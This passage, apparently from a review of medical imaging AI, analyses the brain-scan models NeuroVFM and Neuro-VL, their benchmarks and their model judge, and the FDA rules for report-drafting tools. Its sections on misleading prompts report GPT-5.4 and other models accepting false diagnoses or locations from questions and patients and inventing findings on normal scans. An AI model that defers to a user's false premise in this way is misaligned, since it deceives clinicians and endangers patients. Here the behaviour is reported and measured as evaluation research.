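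The general-purpose models also received less of each scan. They accept only 2D images, so the team gave them every other slice at 224 × 224 pixels. This widened the spacing between slices from 4 mm to 8 mm, enough to miss a small bleed entirely. GPT-5 could take up to 15 volumes per study and Claude only four. Raising GPT-5's limit from five volumes to 15 improved its results only slightly, so the number of volumes was probably not the main problem. The team does not seem to have tested the effect of skipping slices.

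General-purpose models have improved since. In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues, from the same laboratory, tested NeuroVFM on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions and found it 7.1 points behind GPT-5.4, a version from March 2026. The test put NeuroVFM at a disadvantage because it can't answer questions. GPT-5.4 had to answer for it using NeuroVFM's list of findings, which might not mention the detail in question.

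### One silent week at Michigan Medicine

From 18 to 25 January 2026, Kondepudi and colleagues ran the system on every head and neck CT and MRI study at Michigan Medicine, without showing the results to the treating teams. They did this because results on the 300 chosen studies can't show how the system would perform on ordinary days, when most scans are not urgent.

In the test, GPT-5 first checked each generated list against the American Society of Neuroradiology's list of critical findings and flagged any study that might contain one. Clinicians then read the flagged lists and the reason for each scan, but did not see the images, and decided which patients were urgent. The radiologists' reports served as the reference standard.

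The paper gives a total of 1,155 studies, 155 of them with a critical finding. (It also gives 601 MRI and 544 CT studies, which add up to only 1,145.) GPT-5 flagged 187 of NeuroVFM's lists. Of these, 134 belonged to patients with a critical finding, and the clinicians labelled all 134 urgent. They also labelled 13 of the other 53 urgent. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Critical finding | No critical finding | Total |
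|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled urgent | 134 | 13 | 147 |
| Not labelled urgent | 21 | 987 | 1,008 |
| Total | 155 | 1,000 | 1,155 |

From these counts,

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{134}{155} = 86.5\%, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{987}{1000} = 98.7\%$$

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{86.5 + 98.7}{2} = 92.6\%$$

which matches the published figure. If the true total was 1,145, the specificity is still 98.7%. GPT-5's own findings, put through the same two steps, gave a balanced accuracy of 71.2% and missed almost four times as many critical findings.

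A doctor who receives a result needs to know how often it is right:

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{134}{147} = 91.2\%, \qquad \text{negative predictive value} = \frac{987}{1008} = 97.9\%$$

After clinicians removed 40 false flags by hand, about 9 in 10 urgent labels were correct, which is good for an alert system. If every flag from GPT-5 had gone straight to the treating team, 134 of 187 (71.7%) would have been correct.

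These values also depend on how many patients are seriously ill. If $p$ is the share of studies with a critical finding, then

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{0.865\,p}{0.865\,p + 0.013\,(1-p)}$$

At Michigan, $p$ was 13.4%. At an outpatient centre where $p$ was 2%, only about 58% of urgent labels would be correct with the same sensitivity and specificity.

The 97.9% means that one in every 48 studies the system passed as not urgent had a critical finding. If nobody else read the scans, 21 misses a week would amount to three patients a day, or about 1,100 a year, at this one health system. The published interval for sensitivity, 81.0% to 91.6%, corresponds to 13 to 29 misses in a week like this one. Kondepudi and colleagues accept that there is room for improvement before the system could screen scans on its own.

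When a radiologist reads every scan, as at Michigan, a miss by the model causes a delay. If the hospital used the labels to reorder the queue, 147 studies a week would move to the front and the 21 missed studies would wait behind them, perhaps longer than they do now. A silent study can't measure whether patients would benefit overall, which depends on the length of the queue.

The team also audited the studies that GPT-5 had not flagged and moved one that it should have flagged to the flagged group. If this study was among the NeuroVFM results, the system would have missed 22 without the correction, for a sensitivity of 85.8%.

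### Are the missed findings in the encoder's vectors?

In all 21 misses, the generated list omitted the critical finding, so neither GPT-5 nor the clinicians could have caught it. The encoder may have lost the finding, in which case only a better encoder would help. Or the encoder's vectors may have contained the finding and the language model left it out. A classifier that read the vectors directly could then recover it.

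Maye-Lasserre and colleagues found signs of the latter problem in chest CT, where better encoders helped a classifier but not a report generator. In *SelfCue*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for where the information disappears. They trained small classifiers on the vectors at successive stages of a report generator, using the same public chest CT collection, CT-RATE, which has labels for 18 abnormalities.

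The average area under the curve was 0.848 for the encoder's output, between 0.839 and 0.848 across the layers of the language model, and 0.739 for the finished reports. The drop was nearly the same with a different encoder or a larger language model, so it seems to happen when the model turns its internal vectors into words.

This comparison exaggerates the loss, though. A classifier gives each scan a graded score, which tends to raise the area under the curve, while a report mostly records a finding as present or absent. If the scores for scans with and without a finding follow two bell curves of equal width, limiting a classifier with an area of 0.848 to yes-or-no answers would lower its area to about 0.77, even with the best possible cutoff. That would account for most of the difference between 0.848 and 0.739.

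The F1 scores are a fairer test because they are based on yes-or-no answers from both the reports and the classifier. With the best cutoff for each abnormality, the reports reached 0.482, and the published results imply about 0.58 for the classifier on the language model's vectors. The gap is real but probably smaller than the first comparison suggests.

*Decompose and Describe* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) took a more direct approach, asking five medical models a yes-or-no question about each of the 18 abnormalities, then having them write reports on the same chest CT scans. All values are percentages.

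| Model | Asked directly: precision | Recall | F1 | In reports: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuluMed-7B | 33.4 | 87.2 | 46.3 | 52.5 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| RadSight-8B | 45.1 | 66.8 | 49.7 | 43.9 | 30.9 | 34.6 |
| CT-CHAT | 22.7 | 85.0 | 31.4 | 37.4 | 18.1 | 17.8 |
| Lingshu-7B | 27.5 | 59.3 | 24.6 | 28.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.7 | 27.9 | 20.6 | 39.4 | 12.4 | 13.7 |
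| Hypothetical program that always answers yes | 19 | 100 | at most 32 | | | |

Every model found more abnormalities when asked directly than when writing a report, and HuluMed-7B's recall was more than five times as high. But recall also rises when a model answers yes too often. The average scan has 3.43 of the 18 abnormalities, so a program that always answered yes would be right 19% of the time and have an F1 of up to 32. CT-CHAT did no better, and Lingshu-7B and MedGemma did worse. Only HuluMed-7B and RadSight-8B clearly detected more abnormalities than their reports contained.

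Both teams then tried to get the detected findings into the text. Liang and colleagues had a classifier list the likely abnormalities and ran the language model twice for each word, with and without that list. If $\ell_{\text{list}}$ and $\ell_{\text{plain}}$ are the model's scores for each possible next word, the method picks the word with the highest value of

$$\ell_{\text{list}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{list}} - \ell_{\text{plain}})$$

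With $\alpha = 1$, this favours words that the list makes more likely. The share of abnormalities that the reports included rose from 36.5% to 45.2%, while precision fell only from 59.0% to 57.7%. The true gain may be a little smaller, because the team chose $\alpha$ and the classifier's cutoff on the test scans.

Wang and colleagues trained the models to list the abnormalities one body region at a time before writing the report. HuluMed-7B's F1 for reports rose to 51.4, compared with 37.7 after ordinary fine-tuning on reports. This was also higher than its F1 on direct questions.

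These results come from chest CT, and the remedy may not work for brain scans. MEPNet's language model wrote worse reports when it was given a classifier's decisions about brain scans. NeuroVFM could also lose findings through compression. Its diagnostic classifiers used all the visual tokens from a study, but Qwen3-14B received only 64 vectors per volume, which might not preserve a small bleed. Running the classifiers on the 21 missed studies would show how many of the findings were still in the encoder's vectors.

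## Neuro-VL: brain scan reports under misleading prompts

The Michigan laboratory that built NeuroVFM presented a successor, Neuro-VL, in November 2026. NeuroVFM can only list findings, while Neuro-VL writes whole reports, answers questions about CT and MRI scans, and compares a scan with an earlier one. Answering questions brings a new risk, because a doctor may ask about a bleed that isn't there, and a model that accepts the premise will describe it. Zhao and colleagues trained Neuro-VL to resist such questions and then tested whether it did.

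### From the scans to the language model

The team trained Neuro-VL on 911,506 studies from Michigan Medicine, 519,270 of them CT and the rest MRI, about 60% more than NeuroVFM had. Each study came with a radiologist's report. The image encoder learned to match studies with reports, much as LLaVA-Rad's encoder did with chest X-rays. But a brain report may describe a large tumour in one sentence and a tiny old stroke in the next, and an encoder that only has to match whole reports can neglect the stroke. Neuro-VL's encoder therefore produces two vectors per study. One has to match a sentence drawn at random from a summary of the report, and the other has to match the full summary. Training minimises the average of the two losses, which have the same form. For a batch of $K$ studies,

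$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[ \log \frac{e^{v_i \cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_i \cdot t_j/\tau}} + \log \frac{e^{v_i \cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_j \cdot t_i/\tau}} \right]$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector of study $i$, $t_i$ is the vector of its text, and $\tau$ is a trainable number that controls how strongly the loss penalizes mismatched pairs whose vectors are close. The first logarithm rises as the study moves closer to its own text relative to other patients' texts, and the second rises as the text moves closer to its own study.

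The encoder cuts each scan into blocks of 6 × 16 × 16 points, which gives 1,568 visual tokens per scan and 12,544 for a study with eight scans. Tokens draw information from one another in attention layers, and comparing every token with every other in all 24 layers would take about 3.8 billion comparisons. Neuro-VL needs about a fifth as many because it uses a scheme from the laboratory's earlier encoder, HLIP. Sixteen layers compare only tokens from adjacent slices, four compare tokens within one scan, and four compare tokens across the whole study. These last four let the encoder compare a bright spot on one MRI scan with the same spot on another.

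The connector then merges every four neighbouring tokens, so each scan reaches the language model as 392 vectors. NeuroVFM passed on only 64 per volume, so Neuro-VL should be more likely to preserve the signs of a small bleed.

The language model is Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The team tuned the system in two stages. They first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector to reproduce the report summaries, which gives the language model usable visual input before its own weights change. They then trained all three parts on 740,000 visual instruction tuning examples that GPT-5 models had written from the radiologists' reports. The encoder's learning rate was a tenth of the language model's, presumably to preserve what the encoder had already learned.

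### Faults that evaluators found

After each round of training, evaluators with neuroradiology expertise questioned the model about a separate set of scans. The team then changed the training examples to fix the faults they had noticed.

Early versions of Neuro-VL changed their answers when an evaluator reworded the question or the answer options, which suggested that the model relied more on the wording than on the scan. To fix this, the team had Neuro-VL write a reasoning trace before each answer, in which it describes the findings scan by scan and then interprets them.

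Later versions described scans that had not been supplied, such as diffusion-weighted images, an MRI type that shows fresh strokes. The equivalent error in a chest X-ray report is writing "unchanged" without an earlier X-ray. The team added an imaging statement, placed before the trace, that lists the type, orientation and quality of the available scans. Most of this is easy for the model because the scans come with labels.

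The evaluators also found that the model accepted diagnoses or locations assumed in the question. To address this, the team wrote premise-correction examples by pairing a question about one patient's report with a randomly chosen study from another patient. They trained the model to correct the question and describe what the study showed. For example, if the question asked for the size of a left frontal haematoma and the second patient had none, the correct answer would be that there was no such haematoma.

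Zhao and colleagues support the trace and the imaging statement by showing that training loss fell after each was added. This is weak evidence, because in training the trace comes from the radiologist's report and the answer is easy to predict from a correct trace, whereas in use the model has to write the trace itself. The tests on new data are more convincing. On 20 public MRI datasets, Neuro-VL did better than a version that answered directly, and the imaging statement made the model's references to scan types more accurate. The trace also gives a doctor something to check against the images, but, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that the model reached its answer that way.

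### NeuroBench: CT and MRI results

NeuroBench, the team's test set, contains 31,975 closed questions (multiple choice or yes/no) and 3,933 report-writing tasks. The scans come from Michigan and 24 public datasets and cover patients from 21 countries. The team compared Neuro-VL with NeuroVFM, Google's open model Gemma 4, and OpenAI's March 2026 model GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 received every slice of each scan, a fairer test than in the NeuroVFM study, where the general-purpose models received every other slice.

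The closed questions cover the location, appearance and diagnosis of an abnormality. The next table gives the share of correct answers for the CT sets with reports, and some MRI results for comparison. CTRG and MR-RATE are the two public datasets with radiologists' reports. These questions have six options, so guessing would score about 17%.

| Questions | GPT-5.4 | NeuroVFM | Neuro-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
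| Michigan CT, place | 57.5% | 55.8% | 90.6% |
| Michigan CT, appearance | 81.2% | 60.5% | 95.0% |
| Michigan CT, diagnosis | 61.1% | 56.5% | 84.6% |
| CTRG (CT), place | 71.7% | 60.6% | 89.4% |
| CTRG (CT), appearance | 84.7% | 71.2% | 96.3% |
| CTRG (CT), diagnosis | 64.4% | 61.2% | 85.3% |
| Michigan MRI, diagnosis | 58.3% | 57.6% | 81.1% |
| MR-RATE (MRI), place | 51.5% | 43.2% | 81.2% |
| MR-RATE (MRI), appearance | 85.1% | 71.4% | 95.7% |

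Neuro-VL's lead over GPT-5.4 is similar on CT and MRI. It is slightly smaller on the outside CT set than on Michigan's own, which would be expected if some of the lead came from familiarity with the hospital. The lead averaged 15.9 points over all 17 combinations of task and dataset group.

Neuro-VL may also benefit from having learned what the test questions and their wrong options tend to look like, because GPT-5 models wrote them from radiologists' reports in much the same way as they wrote its training questions. For the public datasets without reports, the team took the answers from expert labels and lesion outlines, and the results are more mixed. Neuro-VL diagnosed 90% of the strokes in one MRI set, against 75% for GPT-5.4, but it did slightly worse on one set of meningiomas (64% against 66%). GPT-5.4 correctly identified the location of gliomas, a type of brain tumour, 99% of the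 time in the best-known public set, against 85% for Neuro-VL. These questions cover only the larger lesions, because the team left out studies whose lesion volume was below the dataset's median.

NeuroVFM fell behind GPT-5.4, which shows how short a specialist model's lead can be. When Kondepudi and colleagues published their comparison in *Nature Medicine* in July 2026, AZoLifeSciences' *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (2026) presented NeuroVFM as the winner. The result was correct for GPT-5, but GPT-5.4 had already been out for four months.

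The fall was uneven, though. NeuroVFM kept its lead on most kinds of bleeding in CQ500, the Indian head CT set:

| Finding on CQ500 (balanced accuracy) | GPT-5.4 | NeuroVFM |
|---|---|---|
| Any bleeding in the head | 72.8% | 84.7% |
| Blood in the ventricles | 74.4% | 86.1% |
| Blood on the brain's surface (subarachnoid) | 62.0% | 69.2% |
| Blood between skull and outer membrane (epidural) | 50.8% | 53.7% |
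| Midline shift | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| Skull fracture | 63.7% | 58.8% |

A program that always answered "no" would score 50% on this measure, so neither model could really detect epidural bleeds, which can kill within hours. GPT-5.4 answered from NeuroVFM's list of findings and was instructed to treat anything missing from the list as absent. This rule works better for a yes-or-no question about bleeding than for a question about a lesion's exact appearance.

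### NeuroJudge and the 2.4 wins per loss

To evaluate the reports, the team built NeuroJudge, a model judge that runs on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B and compares two candidate reports with the radiologist's. It is instructed to prefer the report with fewer or less serious errors, counting missed findings, contradictions and unsupported claims. It ignores stock negative sentences unless they deny something the radiologist found. It treats a wrong location as a serious error when the location matters clinically, whereas FORTE ignored whether a finding was on the left or right.

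The judge votes four times on each pair of reports, and their order alternates in case the judge favours the first one. If report A gets two votes and the other two are ties, A wins. If each report gets one vote and the other two are ties, the result is a tie.

To check NeuroJudge, three clinical experts compared reports by GPT-5 and NeuroVFM on 200 Michigan studies, half CT and half MRI. They had the images and the radiologist's report but did not know which model wrote which report. NeuroJudge's choices had a Kendall's tau of 0.55 with the experts' average preference (95% interval 0.47 to 0.64). Each expert's preferences had, on average, a tau of 0.64 with the average of the other two. This comparison slightly favors NeuroJudge, because an average of three opinions is less noisy than an average of two.

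NeuroJudge agreed with the experts better than the word-overlap scores BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1 did, and better than GREEN and RadFact, which the team adapted to brain scans and ran on the same language model. Part of this advantage probably comes from the output format, because NeuroJudge and the experts both chose a winner or a tie, while the other measures give each report a score. Bologna and colleagues had found the same effect with chest X-ray judges.

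As judged by NeuroJudge, Neuro-VL's reports won 2.4 comparisons for every loss to GPT-5.4 (71%, excluding ties) and 5 for every loss to Gemma 4 (83%). Of the 3,933 reports, 1,990 were for CT scans, and Neuro-VL did better than the other models on both CT sets and both MRI sets.

I would trust the direction of this result more than its size. The 200 validation studies contained no reports by Neuro-VL, so nobody has measured whether the judge's verdicts on its reports match those of experts. On the Michigan sets, Neuro-VL also had the advantage of having learned the department's reporting habits. A win is also only a comparison between reports, so it doesn't mean that the winning report is safe.

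Zhao and colleagues then trained the model on 230,000 further examples with a current and an earlier study. On 734 pairs from Michigan, this version correctly described how the disease had developed in 96.9% of questions, against 86.5% for GPT-5.4. Its reports won only 1.4 times per loss. NeuroJudge's published instructions are to ignore all statements about change since an earlier scan. If the team also used them here, this ratio does not reflect the main purpose of a follow-up report. On public tumour scans, the model's estimates of length, width and height were off by 7 to 9 mm on average, too much to track slow growth.

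### Questions that assume a disease

The team also tested this later version with misleading prompts. The first experiment used 320 studies that radiologists had reported as normal (160 head CTs and 160 brain MRIs). The team randomly assigned each study a disease: extensive bleeding, a large stroke, an abscess or pressure on the brain. Each model then answered three wordings of the same request. An answer counted as a success if it did not claim any significant disease.

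| Wording, with an abscess as the example | GPT-5.4 | Neuro-VL |
|---|---|---|
| "Locate and describe any abscess." | 87.7% | 96.1% |
| "Locate and describe the abscess." | 64.1% | 95.6% |
| "Locate and describe the abscess on the left." | 51.4% | 97.3% |

Changing "any" to "the" in the question and adding a side raised the number of findings GPT-5.4 invented in 320 normal studies from about 39 to about 156. Neuro-VL's count stayed between about 9 and 14. If the team used the same general instructions here as in the rest of NeuroBench, it had told GPT-5.4 to check whether the images supported anything the question implied, and to say clearly if they did not.

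The other experiments used no CT, only 246 brain MRI studies, 168 with a glioma and 78 with a recent stroke. The team included one of these two diagnoses in the question, either the correct one or the wrong one. In a separate run, they gave the correct location or a wrong one without naming a disease.

| Share of correct answers | GPT-5.4 | Neuro-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Question names the correct diagnosis | 99.6% | 95.1% |
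| Question names the wrong diagnosis | 44.5% | 90.2% |
| Question gives the correct location | 100% | 100% |
| Question gives a wrong location | 57.7% | 91.5% |

GPT-5.4's 99.6% says little about how well it interprets scans, since a program that simply repeated the diagnosis in the question would score 100%. A simple model separates the two abilities. Suppose a system copies the question's diagnosis in a share $c$ of cases, and otherwise judges from the images and is right with probability $a$. Then

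$$\text{score with correct diagnosis} = c + (1-c)\,a, \qquad \text{score with wrong diagnosis} = (1-c)\,a$$

and $c$ is the difference between the two scores. For GPT-5.4 it is 55%, and for Neuro-VL it is 5%. In the cases where GPT-5.4 did not copy, the model implies that it was right 99% of the time. Those were probably the clearest scans. On NeuroBench's multiple-choice questions, which contain no hint, GPT-5.4 diagnosed 73% of one set of gliomas and 75% of one set of strokes. It can evidently recognise many of these lesions but gives up its own interpretation when the question contradicts it.

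Neuro-VL's results deserve less weight because its premise-correction training used the same kind of question as the tests, one that presupposes something the scan doesn't show. The training might have merely taught the model to contradict the question, but the tests with correct information mostly rule that out, since it accepted every correct location. When the question named the correct diagnosis, it failed in 4.9% of cases, against 0.4% for GPT-5.4, which may be a small side effect of the training.

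The experiments lack harder tests. The team built the training examples by pairing patients at random, so most of the false premises were badly wrong. A doctor's mistake is often closer to the truth, such as calling an old bleed fresh. The experiments did not test cases where a doctor correctly suspects a faint lesion either, which a model trained to resist suggestions might wrongly deny. gpt-oss-20B also marked all the answers, and the check against the three experts covered only its preferences between reports.

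### Why a referral note can mislead a model

Few doctors would ask for the location of an abscess they had no reason to suspect, but they do write a reason for the exam, which report generators such as MAIRA-X receive as input. That note can name a disease, as in "fever and headache, abscess?". In training reports, patients whose notes mention an abscess have one far more often than other patients do, so the note alone makes the word "abscess" more probable in the generated report.

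Some of that influence is proper. If the note and the scan are independent pieces of evidence about a disease $D$, the odds of the disease are

$$\frac{P(D \mid \text{scan, note})}{P(\text{no } D \mid \text{scan, note})} = \frac{P(\text{scan} \mid D)}{P(\text{scan} \mid \text{no } D)} \times \frac{P(D \mid \text{note})}{P(\text{no } D \mid \text{note})}$$

In an invented example, a note raises the chance of an abscess to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and a normal MRI is 50 times as likely in a patient without an abscess as in one with it. After a normal MRI the odds fall to 1 to 450, so the report should say that there is no abscess. A normal CT is weaker evidence against a suspected stroke, because a CT in the first hours can look normal. If the chance of a stroke is 60% given the note, and a normal CT is only twice as likely without a stroke, the chance after a normal CT is still 43%. The impression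 should then warn that an early stroke may not be visible yet. The note should not change the findings in either case, because it doesn't change what is on the scan.

If the note influences the model's findings, the doctor counts the same suspicion twice. The doctor suspects an abscess, the report mentions one because of that suspicion, and the doctor takes the report as independent confirmation.

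Zhao and colleagues also tested this milder form of suggestion. They put symptoms, a supposed earlier scan result or an explicit suspicion before a neutral request to review the images. On the normal studies, GPT-5.4 avoided reporting nonexistent disease in 73.4% to 89.1% of cases, depending on the type of note, and Neuro-VL in 94.4% to 99.7%. The notes caused fewer errors than loaded questions, but still many. Given a history of fever, headache and neurological symptoms, GPT-5.4 described a normal MRI as showing a collection that suggested pus between the brain and the skull. On the tumour and stroke studies, GPT-5.4 remained correct in 70.3% to 86.2% of cases after a misleading note, and Neuro-VL in 86.6% to 95.9%, so the most misleading type of note still led Neuro-VL to the wrong answer in about one case in seven.

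Training against false premises looks more promising than leaving out the note, which would be a poor remedy because a report has to answer the doctor's question and clinical text improved chest X-ray reports when ICGF-CXRMate first selected the relevant parts. There is also some independent support for such training outside imaging. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) had simulated patients wrongly tell nine AI models that they had a particular disease. The models adopted the patient's belief 23.2% of the time on average, sometimes even when the disease was fictional. Larger models and those with medical fine-tuning did so less often. Other text in the prompt can do similar harm, as retrieved reports did with chest X-rays.

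### Untested so far

All of Neuro-VL's tests are retrospective. The training scans include some from other American centres, taken before patients transferred to Michigan, but the reports and habits come largely from one health system. A study of clinicians working with the model is under way, and Zhao and colleagues plan a prospective one.

GPT-5.4 was no longer OpenAI's best model when Neuro-VL was published. GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol in September (The Next Web, *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks*, 2026). There seems to be no published brain CT test yet of GPT-6 Astra or its current rivals from Google and Anthropic. The nearest broad comparison is *NeuroVLM-Bench* (Trojachanec Dineva, Andonov and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models on single slices from brain CT and MRI scans. The best performers were Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Chat, both from 2025. The models were most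 reliable on tumours and only moderately successful on strokes. *Where Are We Now?*, which tested chatbots on CT scans with brain bleeds, is even more dated and describes Grok-2, from August 2024, as the latest multimodal model.

Results this old can mislead because the models improve quickly. In September 2025, none of the leading general-purpose models matched radiology trainees on difficult cases from all parts of the body. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reports that by November, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51%, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for board-certified radiologists. Newer models may also resist false premises better than GPT-5.4 did. This would be easy to test, because the Michigan team has released Neuro-VL's weights and the public part of NeuroBench for non-commercial use, and the paper gives examples of the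 misleading prompts.

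## What regulators have allowed

Neuro-VL, like nearly all the models described so far, is research software. A company needs a regulator's permission before selling such a model to hospitals. By early December 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared programs that mark suspected abnormalities on a scan, but apparently none that drafts reports. South Korea had approved a program that drafts chest X-ray reports.

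### Marking an abnormality and drafting a report

In September 2026, the FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay program through the 510(k) process, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), the program detects and localises four categories of abnormality: nodules, consolidation, abnormalities in the middle of the chest, and abnormalities of the space around the lungs, such as a pneumothorax. The program does not write reports.

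Because the list of outputs is fixed, a developer can collect X-rays with and without each abnormality and measure sensitivity and specificity for each category. A draft report has no such list. "Small left pleural effusion, probably new" covers presence, size, side, change and certainty, and testers have to decide whether writing "trace" instead of "small" would be an error. They may well disagree, as the radiologists who counted errors for ReXVal did. A drafting program's error rate therefore depends on how errors are counted.

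Breadth is a second difficulty. According to Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, Aidoc's drafting program, First Read, is meant to cover more than 100 findings. Suppose a program wrongly reports each finding in 1% of the patients who don't have it, and that these mistakes are independent. With $k$ findings, the chance that a normal X-ray gets at least one invented finding is

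$$1 - 0.99^k$$

which is 3.9% for four findings and 63% for 100. To bring it down to 5%, a program with 100 findings would need a specificity of about 99.95% on each. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, quotes DeepHealth's Sham Sokka on this point. Most existing tools had to show high sensitivity for one finding, he explains, while drafting tools also have to be highly specific.

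Sensitivity is hard to measure for rare findings. If a finding occurs in one X-ray in 10,000, a developer needs about a million X-rays to collect 100 examples. Louis Blankemeier, who runs Cognita, another developer of drafting software, told Palmer that testing every finding would be infeasible. A developer can test only the common and urgent findings, but models tend to do worst on the rare ones.

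Eun Kyoung Hong, who led the AIRead reading study, has evaluated more than 10 drafting models. She told Palmer that the models are generally weak at measuring and precisely locating findings, and that they differ greatly, largely because of where their training data came from.

### Where the American rules draw the line

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that helps doctors make decisions from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet all four of the law's criteria. The first is that it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, and another is that the doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it issued on 29 January, that software with a medical image as input remains a device. A program that reads X-rays is therefore not exempt, even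 if a radiologist checks every draft.

The FDA has become more lenient about software that works only on text, such as a program that takes a radiologist's written findings and proposes a summary with a specific diagnosis. The FDA would have regulated such a program under its 2022 guidance, Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. Under the revised guidance, the agency may choose not to enforce the device rules if a health professional reviews the result and the program does not analyse the image, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). A language model may therefore be able to write the impression from a radiologist's findings without FDA review, but not the findings from the X-ray.

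Some products are close to this line. HOPPR's Presto, on sale since June 2026, drafts a report in the radiologist's own template, using findings from AI models that the practice has chosen (*HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). Other programs analyse the image, but Presto gets its findings from them and not from a radiologist, so the FDA's example doesn't clearly cover it.

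The American College of Radiology sees the 2026 guidance as confirming the earlier position on image analysis. The College adds that online AI services that interpret medical images directly for consumers also generally fall under FDA oversight. That could matter for general-purpose models, since anyone can upload a scan to them.

### Breakthrough Device Designation

Three companies have announced that the FDA gave their drafting software Breakthrough Device Designation. Mosaic Clinical Technologies (2026), which owns Cognita, announced the first in March. Aidoc followed in June and Harrison.ai in late November.

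FDA's breakthrough designation is for devices that could provide more effective treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. According to FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program*, a company with the designation can discuss its development plans and trial protocols with FDA staff, and its later applications get priority. The device must still meet the usual standards of safety and effectiveness before the company may sell it. A company can request the designation at any time before it applies for authorisation, so it may have the designation before running its main trial.

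By the end of 2025, the FDA had granted 1,246 designations and authorised 185 of the designated devices for marketing, or about 15%. Many of the others are presumably still in development, so they have not necessarily failed. The agency generally can't disclose a designation before it authorises the device unless the company has made it public, so other drafting programs may have designations that are not publicly known.

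First Read's designation covers four life-threatening findings, while the program is meant to describe more than 100, according to Aidoc (2026). Aidoc also says First Read uses the same architecture as its cleared triage program for abdominal CT. However, the triage program's clearance is not evidence about the accuracy of chest X-ray text. First Read was still investigational on 30 November, when Aidoc released a study of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

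Radiologists in the United States already use some of these programs in research studies, which can use unauthorised devices if an ethics board approves. Palmer reports such studies at Radiology Partners, the large practice that acquired Cognita, and among Aidoc's customers. Hartford HealthCare, a hospital group in Connecticut, planned to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units.

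The companies have published little evidence to support these programs. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports that Cognita's internal data show an 18% gain in efficiency and improvements in detection of 16% to 65%, depending on the finding. Nina Kottler, whose interview on the benefits of drafts is discussed in the section on live reporting, is Mosaic's chief medical AI officer.

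Harrison.ai reports in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that drafts cut reporting time by 49% (95% interval 43% to 54%) in a pilot reader study. It also reports that, in an internal test on 14 kinds of urgent or important finding, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. The 63% describes only the drafts, so it doesn't account for radiologists deleting correct findings or overlooking ones the drafts omit. It also doesn't count findings the drafts invent.

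### What Harrison.ai publishes about its own model

Harrison.ai has published much more about Harrison.Rad 1.5, a research model for mammograms and X-rays of the whole body. The company trained it on about 6.5 million studies. In the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall and colleagues test it on multiple-choice questions and a mock FRCR, the qualifying exam for British radiologists. The "plus" version can also consult the company's other models.

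| Test | Harrison.Rad 1.5 | Harrison.Rad 1.5+ | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current exam format, median score out of 125 | 73.5 | 86.5 | 44.0 |
| Current exam format, sheets passed out of 16 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Old rapid format, sheets passed out of 70 | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| Multiple choice: diagnosis | 82.0% | 78.0% | 77.6% |
| Multiple choice: normal or abnormal | 82.8% | 78.3% | 70.6% |
| Multiple choice: side of the body | 85.4% | 85.5% | 88.2% |

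The current format has 25 abnormal cases per sheet. Mall and colleagues estimated the pass mark for each sheet with the Angoff method, in which judges estimate how well a barely competent candidate would do on each question. The average pass mark was 73.2, so version 1.5 only just passed on its median sheet, and its mean score of 63.5 was well below the pass mark. The company's radiologists would have set a lower pass mark, about 50%. Ten passes in 16 is compatible with a true pass rate from about 39% to 82%.

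The old rapid format may be closer to daily work, since about half of its cases are normal. Version 1.5 failed three quarters of the sheets in that format. Version 1.5+ did worse, which Mall and colleagues attribute to its tendency to write detailed descriptions, a disadvantage when a case is normal.

Harrison.ai built the mock exam itself from data it had not used in training, and a model graded the answers in the current format. GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning turned off, the Gemini model was the smaller Flash version, and Claude Opus 4.7 was limited to 100 tokens (roughly 75 words) per answer. The other models all scored far below the pass mark, so better settings might not have changed the order, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

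Version 1.5 chose the wrong side in about one in seven questions about sides, although each question listed the possible answers. That error rate is a useful warning for drafting reports.

The outside evidence concerns the previous model, Harrison.Rad 1. The report cites a challenge run by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology, with 117 cases and 2,840 evaluations. Participants found 65.4% of the model's reports clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of the radiologists' reports. This result is less favorable than the company's own tests, and probably a better guide to how much correction a draft needs. In a separate *American Journal of Roentgenology* study of several models, every reader preferred Harrison.Rad 1 to the others, and it had the lowest hallucination rate, at 5.7%.

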